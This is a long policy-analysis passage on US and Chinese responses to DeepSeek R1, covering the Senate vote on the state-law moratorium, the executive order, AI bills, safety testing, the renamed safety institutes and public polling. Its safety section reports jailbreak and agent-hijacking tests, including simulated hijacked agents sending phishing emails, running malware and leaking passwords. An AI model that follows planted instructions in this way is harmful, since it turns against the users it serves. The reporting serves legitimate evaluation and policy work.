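On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted with the majority. Shortly before, he had listed those who "hated the moratorium", including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. He did not mention the Republican governors. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

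The vote count overstates the opposition. Once supporters knew they would lose, they gained nothing by voting for an unpopular measure, and Cruz acknowledged that many colleagues would have preferred not to vote on it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them to remove it. The safest conclusion is that at least four would probably have joined them.

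The House's earlier approval of the moratorium is also a poor measure of opinion, because the moratorium was one of hundreds of provisions in a tax bill that passed by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had.

The Senate result also has an ordinary explanation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied past preemption laws and found that Congress does not typically override state laws without a federal replacement, and that major preemption laws have usually had bipartisan support. The moratorium had no replacement and was part of a bill that only one party supported, so it would have been unusual whatever its subject.

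But securitization is supposed to overcome ordinary obstacles like these. If senators had accepted that state AI laws put the nation's survival at risk, they should have been willing to set aside custom, internet grants and their governors' complaints, at least for a while, but they were not. In Roe's terms, the Senate was the formal audience and refused its support. Most senators agreed that China was a danger, but they rejected the claim linking this danger to state laws. They had good reason to reject it, because hardly any state rules on model development had been in force when DeepSeek caught up.

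### From the Senate to an executive order

The administration then tried methods that needed less agreement. The Action Plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding, and it directed the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether such laws interfered with the commission's work. The plan also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it did not explain which laws qualified.

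Republicans in Congress also tried again to block state AI laws. In September 2025 Darrell Issa chaired a House hearing on the "Californication" of AI regulation. Bloomberg Government's *'Californication' of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025) reports that supporters still feared losing the country's technological lead to adversaries such as China. That autumn, some members tried to add a moratorium to the annual defense act. The Institute for Law & AI thought this unlikely to succeed, partly because any agreement would have to satisfy both the industry and its critics. Congress passed the act in December with the bans on DeepSeek but without a moratorium. Concern about China was therefore enough to get Congress to act against DeepSeek, but not to block state AI laws.

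On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that the country needed a single national policy to win a race with adversaries. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and officials to withhold some internet funding from states that had them. The threat to internet grants had helped defeat the moratorium in the Senate. The order did not need the Senate's approval, so the president was both the securitizing actor and most of the formal audience.

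The order counts as an exceptional measure under Floyd's definition if one accepts competition with adversaries as a security threat, since it uses federal lawyers and grants for a new purpose. Its legal effect is much weaker than the moratorium's would have been, because a president cannot repeal a state law and federal lawyers who sue a state still have to convince a judge. All 50 states considered AI bills in 2025 and 38 passed some, according to WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan*, which calls the order controversial.

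The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published as a framework in March 2026. House Republican leaders promised to act on it, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general preemption law. In January 2026 Sacks had blamed another domestic obstacle, warning that America could lose the AI race through too much "pessimism" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

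### Would deregulation make America safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is a race and that national security is at stake, but argues that removing safeguards still makes a country less secure. Abiri calls the belief that it makes a country more secure the "Regulation Sacrifice", and dates its rise to 2022, well before R1.

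According to Abiri, the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. **A lead lasts.** Abiri replies that rivals soon catch up. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
2. **Regulation slows innovation a good deal.** Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped to produce the electric car makers Tesla and BYD.
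3. **Speed adds more to security than the missing safeguards take away.** Abiri expects more disinformation and cyberattacks in the near term, easier access to biological weapons after that, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control.

A simple model helps to separate two versions of this argument. Suppose that a country which drops its safeguards gains an advantage worth *g*, that its rival loses the same amount, and that the missing safeguards expose both countries to harm *h*. The results for America are then:

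| | China keeps its safeguards | China drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **America keeps its safeguards** | 0 | −*g* − *h* |
| **America drops them** | *g* − *h* | −2*h* |

If *g* is larger than *h*, America does better by dropping its safeguards whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both drop them, and each ends up worse off by 2*h* than if neither had. This is the trap that Abiri's title suggests, and the two countries could escape it only by agreement. If *g* is smaller than *h*, America should keep its safeguards even if China drops its own. Abiri's three replies are in effect arguments for this second case, that the advantage is small and the harm large. This claim is more ambitious and, if true, more useful, because Washington could act on it without trusting Beijing.

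Abiri's evidence for a small advantage is mixed. The narrowing gap shows that leads are short, but it also means that America could lose its lead through a short delay. Even a brief lead may be enough if it comes at the right time. If powerful AI speeds up its own development, as Amodei thinks possible, *g* could be enormous. But a company that gained time by skipping tests would then be using an untested system to build the next one, which is the danger Abiri fears most.

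On the second assumption, Thierer told the House Judiciary Committee in September 2025 that Europe's lag in technology shows the harm regulation does. Europe does lag, but it also has less venture capital and a more divided market, and the EU's AI Act took effect only in August 2024. China's record doesn't clearly support either side. Abiri notes that Beijing dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI in 2023, apparently to help its companies, but kept security assessments, filings on algorithms and strict rules on content. DeepSeek succeeded under those rules, though they applied only to services for the public and so may not have slowed research much.

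The best answer to Abiri is that most state AI laws have little to do with the dangers in the article. Thierer counted almost 1,000 state and local proposals in 2025. A law about automated hiring may be a good one, but it does not keep anyone from making a biological weapon. Congress could override hundreds of such laws and barely increase *h*, while saving small companies much legal work. This is a convincing defense of careful preemption, but not of the 2025 moratorium, which would also have blocked laws on the most dangerous uses of advanced models, including the safety law California passed that September, and would have put nothing in their place.

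Abiri also overstates how well the race argument works in politics when he writes that treating AI leadership as national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Abiri's many quotations show that the argument was common in both parties, and it may well have discouraged Congress from writing federal rules. But the Senate easily resisted it when voting on whether to remove existing rules.

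### Federal regulation in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the main proposals in Congress on advanced AI would add federal rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the moratorium, none would override stronger state laws.

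The proposals differ in strictness. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which the race argument was meant to rule out. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

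None of the three is law, and unfinished bills will lapse with the current Congress in January.

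## Safety: how tests of DeepSeek's models were used

Under any of these bills, officials would test AI models and decide which ones are dangerous. Researchers have been testing DeepSeek's models since January 2025, and they largely agree that it is easier to get harmful answers from these models than from the leading American ones, but they agree much less about what follows from this. American officials treated the weakness as a reason to avoid Chinese AI, while some scientists saw a danger that all countries shared and that a race would make worse. The Trump administration was also arguing at the time that concern about safety held America back.

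### Tests of R1

The network equipment company Cisco published the first widely reported test on 31 January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), four days after Nvidia's shares fell. Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They used an automated program to jailbreak R1, meaning that it disguised the requests to get past the model's refusals. This worked for all 50 prompts, and the whole test cost less than $50.

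Some American models did nearly as badly as R1. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 86% of the harmful prompts, and Futurism gives a figure of 96% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. The test had 50 prompts, so R1 and Llama were only two answers apart, too few to show that either was worse. OpenAI's o1 complied with 26% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. OpenAI's March submission to the White House presented DeepSeek as a danger and linked to Cisco's post, although GPT-4o had failed most of the same test.

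Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. Llama's result counts against low spending as the explanation, since Meta had spent heavily on that model. Cisco also had a commercial interest, because it advised businesses to use outside suppliers' products to protect AI applications and sells such products itself.

Academic tests had similar results. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that the models held up well against direct harmful questions but not against jailbreaks, and that they behaved quite differently in Chinese and English. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model released that January. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also did better than R1, and only the much older GPT-3.5 seemed to do worse.

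Amodei described a narrower test in his February interview with ChinaTalk. Anthropic asks models for information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had no blocks at all. But a model that refuses nothing is dangerous only if it can also provide useful information. Amodei did not think the models of the time were dangerous in this way, though he thought they might be later that year or the next. He did not say how many questions Anthropic had asked or how other models had scored, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

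### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek published more detailed results than either company. The results appear in a later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, which came out in September 2025 alongside a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports. Some scores date from April 2025, so DeepSeek can't have had all the results when it released the model.

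The company's researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, which made 1,120 questions. They then combined questions from this set with jailbreaks drawn from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe, unsafe or a refusal. The shares of unsafe answers were:

| Model | Direct questions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without DeepSeek's filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
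| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 without DeepSeek's filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba, open-weight) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The filter is a separate program in DeepSeek's own service. It searches conversations for suspicious keywords and sends any conversation containing them to V3, which judges whether to withdraw the answer. People who download R1 do not get the filter unless they build one. The downloaded weights are better for privacy than DeepSeek's app but lack most of its protection against misuse. The filter also makes the service less helpful, since R1 refused 27% of the direct questions with it and 6% without it.

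DeepSeek rates the safety of unfiltered R1 as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions but much too generous for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. Filters on the American models might account for some of that difference, but they don't explain the gap between R1 and V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model and also tested without a filter. Reasoning training seems to have made R1 easier to jailbreak, which gives some support to Cisco's suspicion about DeepSeek's methods. Qwen's result suggests that the weakness was not shared by all Chinese open models.

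### The American government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1 of May 2025 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks covered subjects ranging from software engineering to censorship.

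NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. NIST's announcement gives only the ratio, which could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

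As Ticong (2025) points out in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, not through the company's service. DeepSeek's filter therefore did not protect the models. This is the right test for a business that plans to run the weights itself, but it is a poor guide to DeepSeek's own service, which blocked most jailbreaks in the company's tests.

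Eric Hartford, a developer known for open models with few refusals, said the evaluation demonized DeepSeek. He complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, which he thinks generally have fewer layers of protection. But gpt-oss is an open-weight model, and evidence suggests such models can be fairly cautious. In *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), gpt-oss gave detailed answers to only 5% of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 32% for R1. Hartford's complaint that CAISI left out older American models is more convincing. GPT-4o had done nearly as badly as R1 in Cisco's test only eight months before the evaluation.

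The FlagEval figures come from a project of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory. On its own set of 96 jailbreak prompts, the updated R1 failed on 39.6%, GPT-4.1 on 6.2%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on none. The rates differ from CAISI's because the jailbreaks differed, but DeepSeek again came last. CAISI's basic finding is therefore hard to dismiss as American propaganda.

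### Later models

DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, came out in April 2026. CAISI (2026) reported that the model was about eight months behind the best American models and cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI reported no safety or security tests of V4 at the time. The research group FAR.AI tested V4's safeguards that spring and reported in *Security Stress Test* that jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area of serious harm it tested.

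By July, CAISI was including V4 in its safety comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is mainly about a model from another Chinese company. GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak and hijack than the other Chinese open models tested, but it still answered sensitive questions about biology far more often than the American models did. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' external filters on and the Chinese models without any, which the researchers say matches how people would normally use each model. They add that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so a good score on such a test does not mean the weights are safe to release.

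American companies' models also fail under enough pressure. In May 2026, two Cisco researchers reported in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang 2026) that leading closed models failed when an attacker kept trying over several messages. They concluded that failure rates from single messages might not be enough to guide safety decisions. The models' ranking also changed with the kind of test. DeepSeek's models are probably still weaker on safety than the best American ones, but the gap in any one test should not be taken too literally.

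### Safety as a reason to exclude Chinese models

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's 2025 evaluation as a contest between American AI and "adversary AI". In a statement published by NIST, he said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His wording treated technical flaws as a threat from an enemy. CAISI was more careful. According to MeriTalk, it called the results preliminary, said that its measures had "methodological limitations", and said it was not claiming that any model was better overall.

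Representative Darin LaHood, who co-wrote the bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, hoped the evaluation would win it more bipartisan support, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports. Divyansh Kaushik, of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that the spread of Chinese models was "like Huawei on steroids". The bill stayed in committee, so the evaluation does not seem to have helped it much.

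How far the tests support a ban depends on who is at risk. Hijacking harms the person or agency using the model, so it is a good reason to keep DeepSeek's models away from government email and files. Jailbreaking mostly endangers other people. Summarizing a memo with DeepSeek does not become riskier for a clerk because a criminal could get the model to help with a crime, and the criminal can download the weights even if the clerk's agency bans the model. The only way to deal with that danger is to influence what developers release, and American bans on government use have little influence on DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou.

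The main official case for excluding DeepSeek left out the model's harmful answers. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP listed four findings, which concerned data, propaganda, the alleged copying of American models and restricted chips. The committee was more concerned with what China might do to Americans through DeepSeek, or had taken from them to build it, than with what a third party might do with the model.

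### Safety as a shared danger

The first full International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. Governments had commissioned it after the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led about a hundred experts in writing it, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, including China, and by international organizations. The report warns that competition can lead companies and countries to put less effort into managing risks, and that a developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them. Its contributors had finished nearly all of it before R1 came out, so these warnings were not a response to DeepSeek.

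Bengio applied the argument to DeepSeek in an interview with *The Guardian* that week. He said that R1 meant a closer race, which was usually bad for safety. In his view, a company that believes it is far ahead has time to be careful, but if it thinks a rival has caught up, it will want to move faster and may pay less attention to safety.

Amodei reasoned about races in nearly the same way, but he wanted to widen America's lead with chip controls. Bengio's argument gives both sides a reason to agree on limits, since each would be safer if the other slowed down too. Amodei doubted that the two sides would agree on much without better evidence. He told ChinaTalk that people who wanted a pause should first produce compelling evidence of a threat to "the United States, China and every other country in the world".

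In the terms of securitization theory, Amodei was explaining why macrosecuritization had failed. Its audience would have to include both Washington and Beijing, and neither was persuaded. He still treated the danger as a shared one when he discussed his company's bioweapons test, urging DeepSeek's engineers to take the risks seriously and saying he would be happy for them to copy Anthropic's safety methods. OpenAI had used a similar result, from Cisco's test, to argue for keeping DeepSeek out, whereas Amodei used his to ask DeepSeek for more care, although he also wanted to deny it chips.

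There is little evidence that R1 itself made American companies less careful. Altman promised on 27 January to bring some releases forward, which fits Bengio's argument, but this doesn't show that OpenAI cut any safety tests to do so. American companies were also already racing one another before most of them had heard of DeepSeek. Bengio's mechanism is plausible, and R1 probably added to the pressure, but it is impossible to say by how much.

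### Safety as a burden, and the renamed institutes

Vice President Vance's speech in Paris reflected the third view, that concern about safety holds American companies back. This view favors deregulation and could have led to the closure of the American AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in late 2023 to test advanced models.

Britain was the first to rename its institute. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as the use of AI to help make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit other crimes, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the announcement, Kyle did not give DeepSeek as the reason. The institute already worked on most of the dangers he listed, so its emphasis changed more than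 its purpose.

In June, Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI kept the job of testing commercial models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and companies take part voluntarily. NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for such testing. Its other tasks are to assess adversaries' AI systems, the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models.

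The international network of safety institutes dropped the word too. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

The view that safety is a burden and the view that Chinese models are unsafe both shaped the American institute. The first explains why Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and distanced it from regulation, and the second gave it new work on adversaries' models. DeepSeek probably had little to do with the renaming, since the administration had turned against Biden's AI policy before the alarm. It is more likely to have influenced the work on adversaries' models, which was not in the baseline. NIST presents the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models as a response to Trump's AI Action Plan.

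Both institutes kept the idea of a shared danger, mostly under the name of security. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is much the same whatever the institute is called. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, and compared them with those of American models. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes ran the American models without their outside filters to measure their full abilities. The American companies therefore had more dangerous models but also stronger protections around them.

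### China's safety policy after R1

The China AI Safety and Development Association was launched in February 2025, alongside the Paris summit, as China's counterpart to the Western institutes. China put "safety" in the name while Britain and the United States were dropping the word. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

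The association mainly represents China in international discussions. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do, and it cannot impose rules on Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think that several of its experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government probably supports it mostly to take part in global discussions. They trace the association to years of work by a small group of scientists and advisers, not to R1. They also expected it to have trouble working with Washington, partly because the Trump administration emphasized opportunity over safety.

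A study for the Carnegie Endowment argues that R1 affected Chinese policy by changing how confident the country's leaders felt. It says they loosen control to encourage growth when they feel behind in technology, as they did after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and tighten it when they feel strong, as they did with China's technology companies from 2020 to 2022. R1 made the leaders more confident, but the economy was weak, and investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year. On this theory, they had reasons both to tighten control and to loosen it.

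The study gives several signs of tighter control. In March 2025 regulators adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. Provincial officials reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, and some of the company's staff handed in their passports. In April, Xi Jinping warned the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. The restrictions on DeepSeek are the clearest effect of R1, but they protect a valuable company's secrets and don't make its models safer. The labeling rules are weaker evidence, because regulators had published a draft in September 2024. The Communist Party had also called for a system of AI safety supervision in July 2024, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. As in Washington, it is hard to know which policies would have been adopted without R1.

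The meaning of "safety" also differs between China and the United States. The Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, and in Chinese AI policy it has long included control over political content. DeepSeek's filter uses V3 to look for advice on weapons, crime and self-harm, according to instructions printed in *DeepSeek-R1*. The instructions also require answers to follow local policies and forbid help with getting around internet restrictions. Huawei has since trained its own version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe (mentioned by Ticong), to avoid politically sensitive subjects as well as harmful ones. A Chinese regulator could count both kinds of refusal as safety, while CAISI counts the political kind as a defect.

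## The public in the United States and China

Neither government held a public vote on AI policy after R1. In Roe's terms, ordinary Americans could give only moral support, by agreeing that Chinese AI was a danger to the country. Polls give a fair idea of whether they agreed, if one reads the questions closely.

### Who had heard of DeepSeek

Most American voters had still never heard of DeepSeek in mid-February 2025, more than two weeks after Nvidia's shares fell. Morning Consult polled 2,076 registered voters on 13–15 February for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, *National Tracking Poll*, 2025). Of these, 57% said they had never heard of DeepSeek, 26% had heard of it but didn't know much about it, 10% were somewhat familiar with it, and 7% were familiar with it. In the same poll, 19% had never heard of ChatGPT. A Caltech survey found similar awareness of DeepSeek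 among registered voters, 42% of whom had heard of it, compared with 74% for OpenAI.

DeepSeek reached first place in Apple's chart, but by these numbers no more than about 17% of voters had tried it by mid-February, assuming everyone who had used it would call themselves at least somewhat familiar with it. The downloads are also weak evidence of alarm, since people do not usually install an app they see as a threat. Nor do they need to be explained by enthusiasm for China, since the app was free and did what a rival charged for. An opinion piece published by Resilience nonetheless treats the popularity of DeepSeek, and of the Chinese social network RedNote during TikTok's troubles that January, as "an overwhelming embrace of China". The downloads show at most that the people who installed DeepSeek were not frightened enough of China to avoid it.

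### Concern about China

*A 'Sputnik Moment'?* (Issues & Insights, 2025) reports a TIPP poll taken on 29–31 January, near the height of the alarm. TIPP asked 1,478 adults online how concerned they were about China "potentially surpassing the U.S." in developing AI. 28% were very concerned, 32% somewhat concerned and 28% not very or not at all concerned. Concern was highest among Republicans, at 68%, compared with 58% among Democrats and 55% among independents. In the same poll, 54% said the government should "invest more in artificial intelligence to stay competitive with China". Schumer had called for nearly the same thing in the Senate that week.

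The headline's claim that a majority "fear" losing the lead overstates these results, because most of those people were only "somewhat concerned". The spending question gave respondents a reason to say yes and did not mention a cost. Asked which aspect of AI worried them most, 22% chose national security, about as many as chose misinformation (24%) or jobs (21%). Issues & Insights gives no answers to the same questions from before R1, so the poll cannot show whether DeepSeek made people more worried.

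Much of the worry may have predated DeepSeek. If 60% of people were concerned about China and only 43% had heard of DeepSeek two weeks later, at least 17% were concerned without having heard of it. This figure is rough because one poll sampled adults and the other registered voters, but it fits Balzacq's view that securitization depends heavily on context.

Later surveys asked how much American leadership in AI matters, and their headline figures seem to disagree. The figures appear in three reports: Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, on a 2025 Gallup survey; RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*; and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), on its survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026.

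| Survey | What respondents rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Importance of the US having more advanced AI than other countries | 79% important |
| RAND | Importance of the US being the world leader in AI, up to 10 | 72% chose 6 or more; 37% chose 10 |
| Pew Research Center | Importance of the US being the world's leader in developing AI, from "extremely" to "not at all" | 43% extremely or very important; 34% somewhat |

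The 79% and Pew's 43% are much closer than they look, because adding the "somewhat important" responses brings Pew's figure to 77%. About three-quarters of Americans apparently think it matters whether their country leads, and perhaps four in ten think it matters a lot. RAND sees "strong alignment" between public attitudes and the administration's competitive posture. The surveys show agreement on the goal of leading, but none of these questions covered the measures the administration wanted to take to reach it.

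Answers also varied widely by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important, as did 56% of people aged 65 or over and 26% of those under 30. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that only 22% of all adults chose "extremely important", the answer one would expect from somebody who thought the nation's survival was at stake.

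Wording has a larger effect when pollsters ask who is ahead. Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, and 36% said China, 12% the United States and 18% neither, while 33% were not sure. A month earlier, on 18–19 May 2026, RMG Research had asked 1,000 registered voters who was leading the world in AI research and development. According to Napolitan News Service's *Mixed Views on Strength of U.S. Versus China* (2026), 33% said China and 32% the United States. China's share is similar in both surveys, but America's is nearly three times as large in RMG's. RMG also asked about the two countries' economies and armed forces, on which more voters favored the United States, and these questions may have made them feel more patriotic. Registered voters may also be more willing than other adults to name a country rather than say they don't know.

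Americans who thought China was ahead in AI did not get that view from President Trump. On the day Pew published its results, he said, "We're leading China. We want to keep it that way", according to the South China Morning Post. People in other countries also thought China was ahead. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that in 11 of them, including Canada, Britain and France, a clear majority thought China had overtaken the United States. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japan's and then America's. People can evidently believe that China makes the best AI without wanting to use it or being especially alarmed.

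Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) compares the 15% of Americans who were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in a decade with the nearly half who thought in 1965 that it was ahead of Russia in the space race. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the first figure is a forecast while the second describes the present, and because by 1965 the United States had spent eight years and a great deal of money catching up. A poll from the weeks after Sputnik would be a fairer match.

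### Safety rules or speed

Most Americans choose safety over speed in AI development when pollsters ask them to pick between the two. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. In the same survey, 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way, so most of those who chose safety also believed that the competition was happening.

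Gallup's partner in the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete with China. The think tank had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes the finding more credible. Other surveys with similar findings came from groups that did want them. A coalition of artists' organizations commissioned the survey described in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), and the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety laws, published *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians*.

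Gallup's wording still favored the rules. "Maintain" suggests that rules already exist and that somebody wants to remove them, and "data security" attracts people who only want their personal details kept private. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents had in mind. It also described the drawback of rules as slower development, without saying that China might take the lead. That omission matters most here because opponents of regulation say it would make the country lose its lead.

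In a Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if America might cede its lead in AI to China, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In March 2025, two months after the DeepSeek alarm, a majority of 2,299 voters had preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. Republicans were less keen in 2026, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. Swartz gives no percentages for either choice, so it is unclear how many people change their minds when a question mentions China. To find out, a pollster would have to tell a random half of a sample that rules would slow AI down and the other half that China would take the lead.

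GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* described an earlier survey experiment that tested such messages on Americans, and concluded that warning people about an arms race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". Voters in the March 2025 survey did not see a conflict until someone pointed it out. Most also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down.

Question order can affect poll results as much as wording. In the February 2025 poll for ARI, 58% of voters worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots, and 24% that it would go too far. But Morning Consult had just asked them about chatbots that form romantic relationships with users, whether children under 16 should have access to them, and who is to blame if a chatbot encourages self-harm. Those questions probably made voters more likely to favor regulation.

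Even so, the surveys agree often enough to suggest that Americans largely accept that there is a threat but don't see it as a reason to drop safety rules. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports Gallup research in which 87% of respondents thought AI attacks by foreign governments at least somewhat likely. The Senate drew the same distinction when it voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, though the polls don't show that senators were following public opinion. David Sacks still argued the opposite in 2026, telling Fox Business that with an "FDA for AI" America "could lose this AI race to China", according to *People around the world see a winner on AI*.

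Trust in AI may explain people's preference for rules or speed better than competition with China does. In Gallup's 2025 figures, 30% of those who wanted to keep the rules trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who wanted speed. *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), Gallup's survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, found that trust was still low and that people had become less optimistic about AI's effects on jobs and the economy. People who doubt that AI will do much good have little reason to want faster development, regardless of which country is ahead. Answering a poll takes no commitment, though, and none of these surveys shows how many people would change their vote over AI.

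### One chip, four readings

Online discussions show what people say about DeepSeek without a pollster's prompting. In a study summarized in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026), Liu and Widder compared four bodies of text from the months after R1's release. US government documents and articles from Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency, represented official views. The other two were discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site popular with engineers.

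The comparison tied each of three themes to a physical object: sovereignty to a chip, scale to a data center, and openness to a file of model weights. It then examined the political stories that four groups told about each object. The chip, Nvidia's H800, gave the clearest contrast because the groups drew different lessons from DeepSeek's use of it.

| Body of text | What the chip meant |
|---|---|
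| US government | A chokepoint that leaks |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed |
| Reddit | Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu | Continuing dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software |

The House committee's report on DeepSeek is an example of the first reading, since the committee accuses Nvidia of designing chips to get around the controls and asks whether other chips reached China through Singapore. Chinese state media outlet Xinhuanet wrote in March 2025 that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold China back. The engineers on Zhihu were less triumphant. They cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on an American company's software. Yasir Atalan had made a similar point to American readers, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang hoped this dependence would continue.

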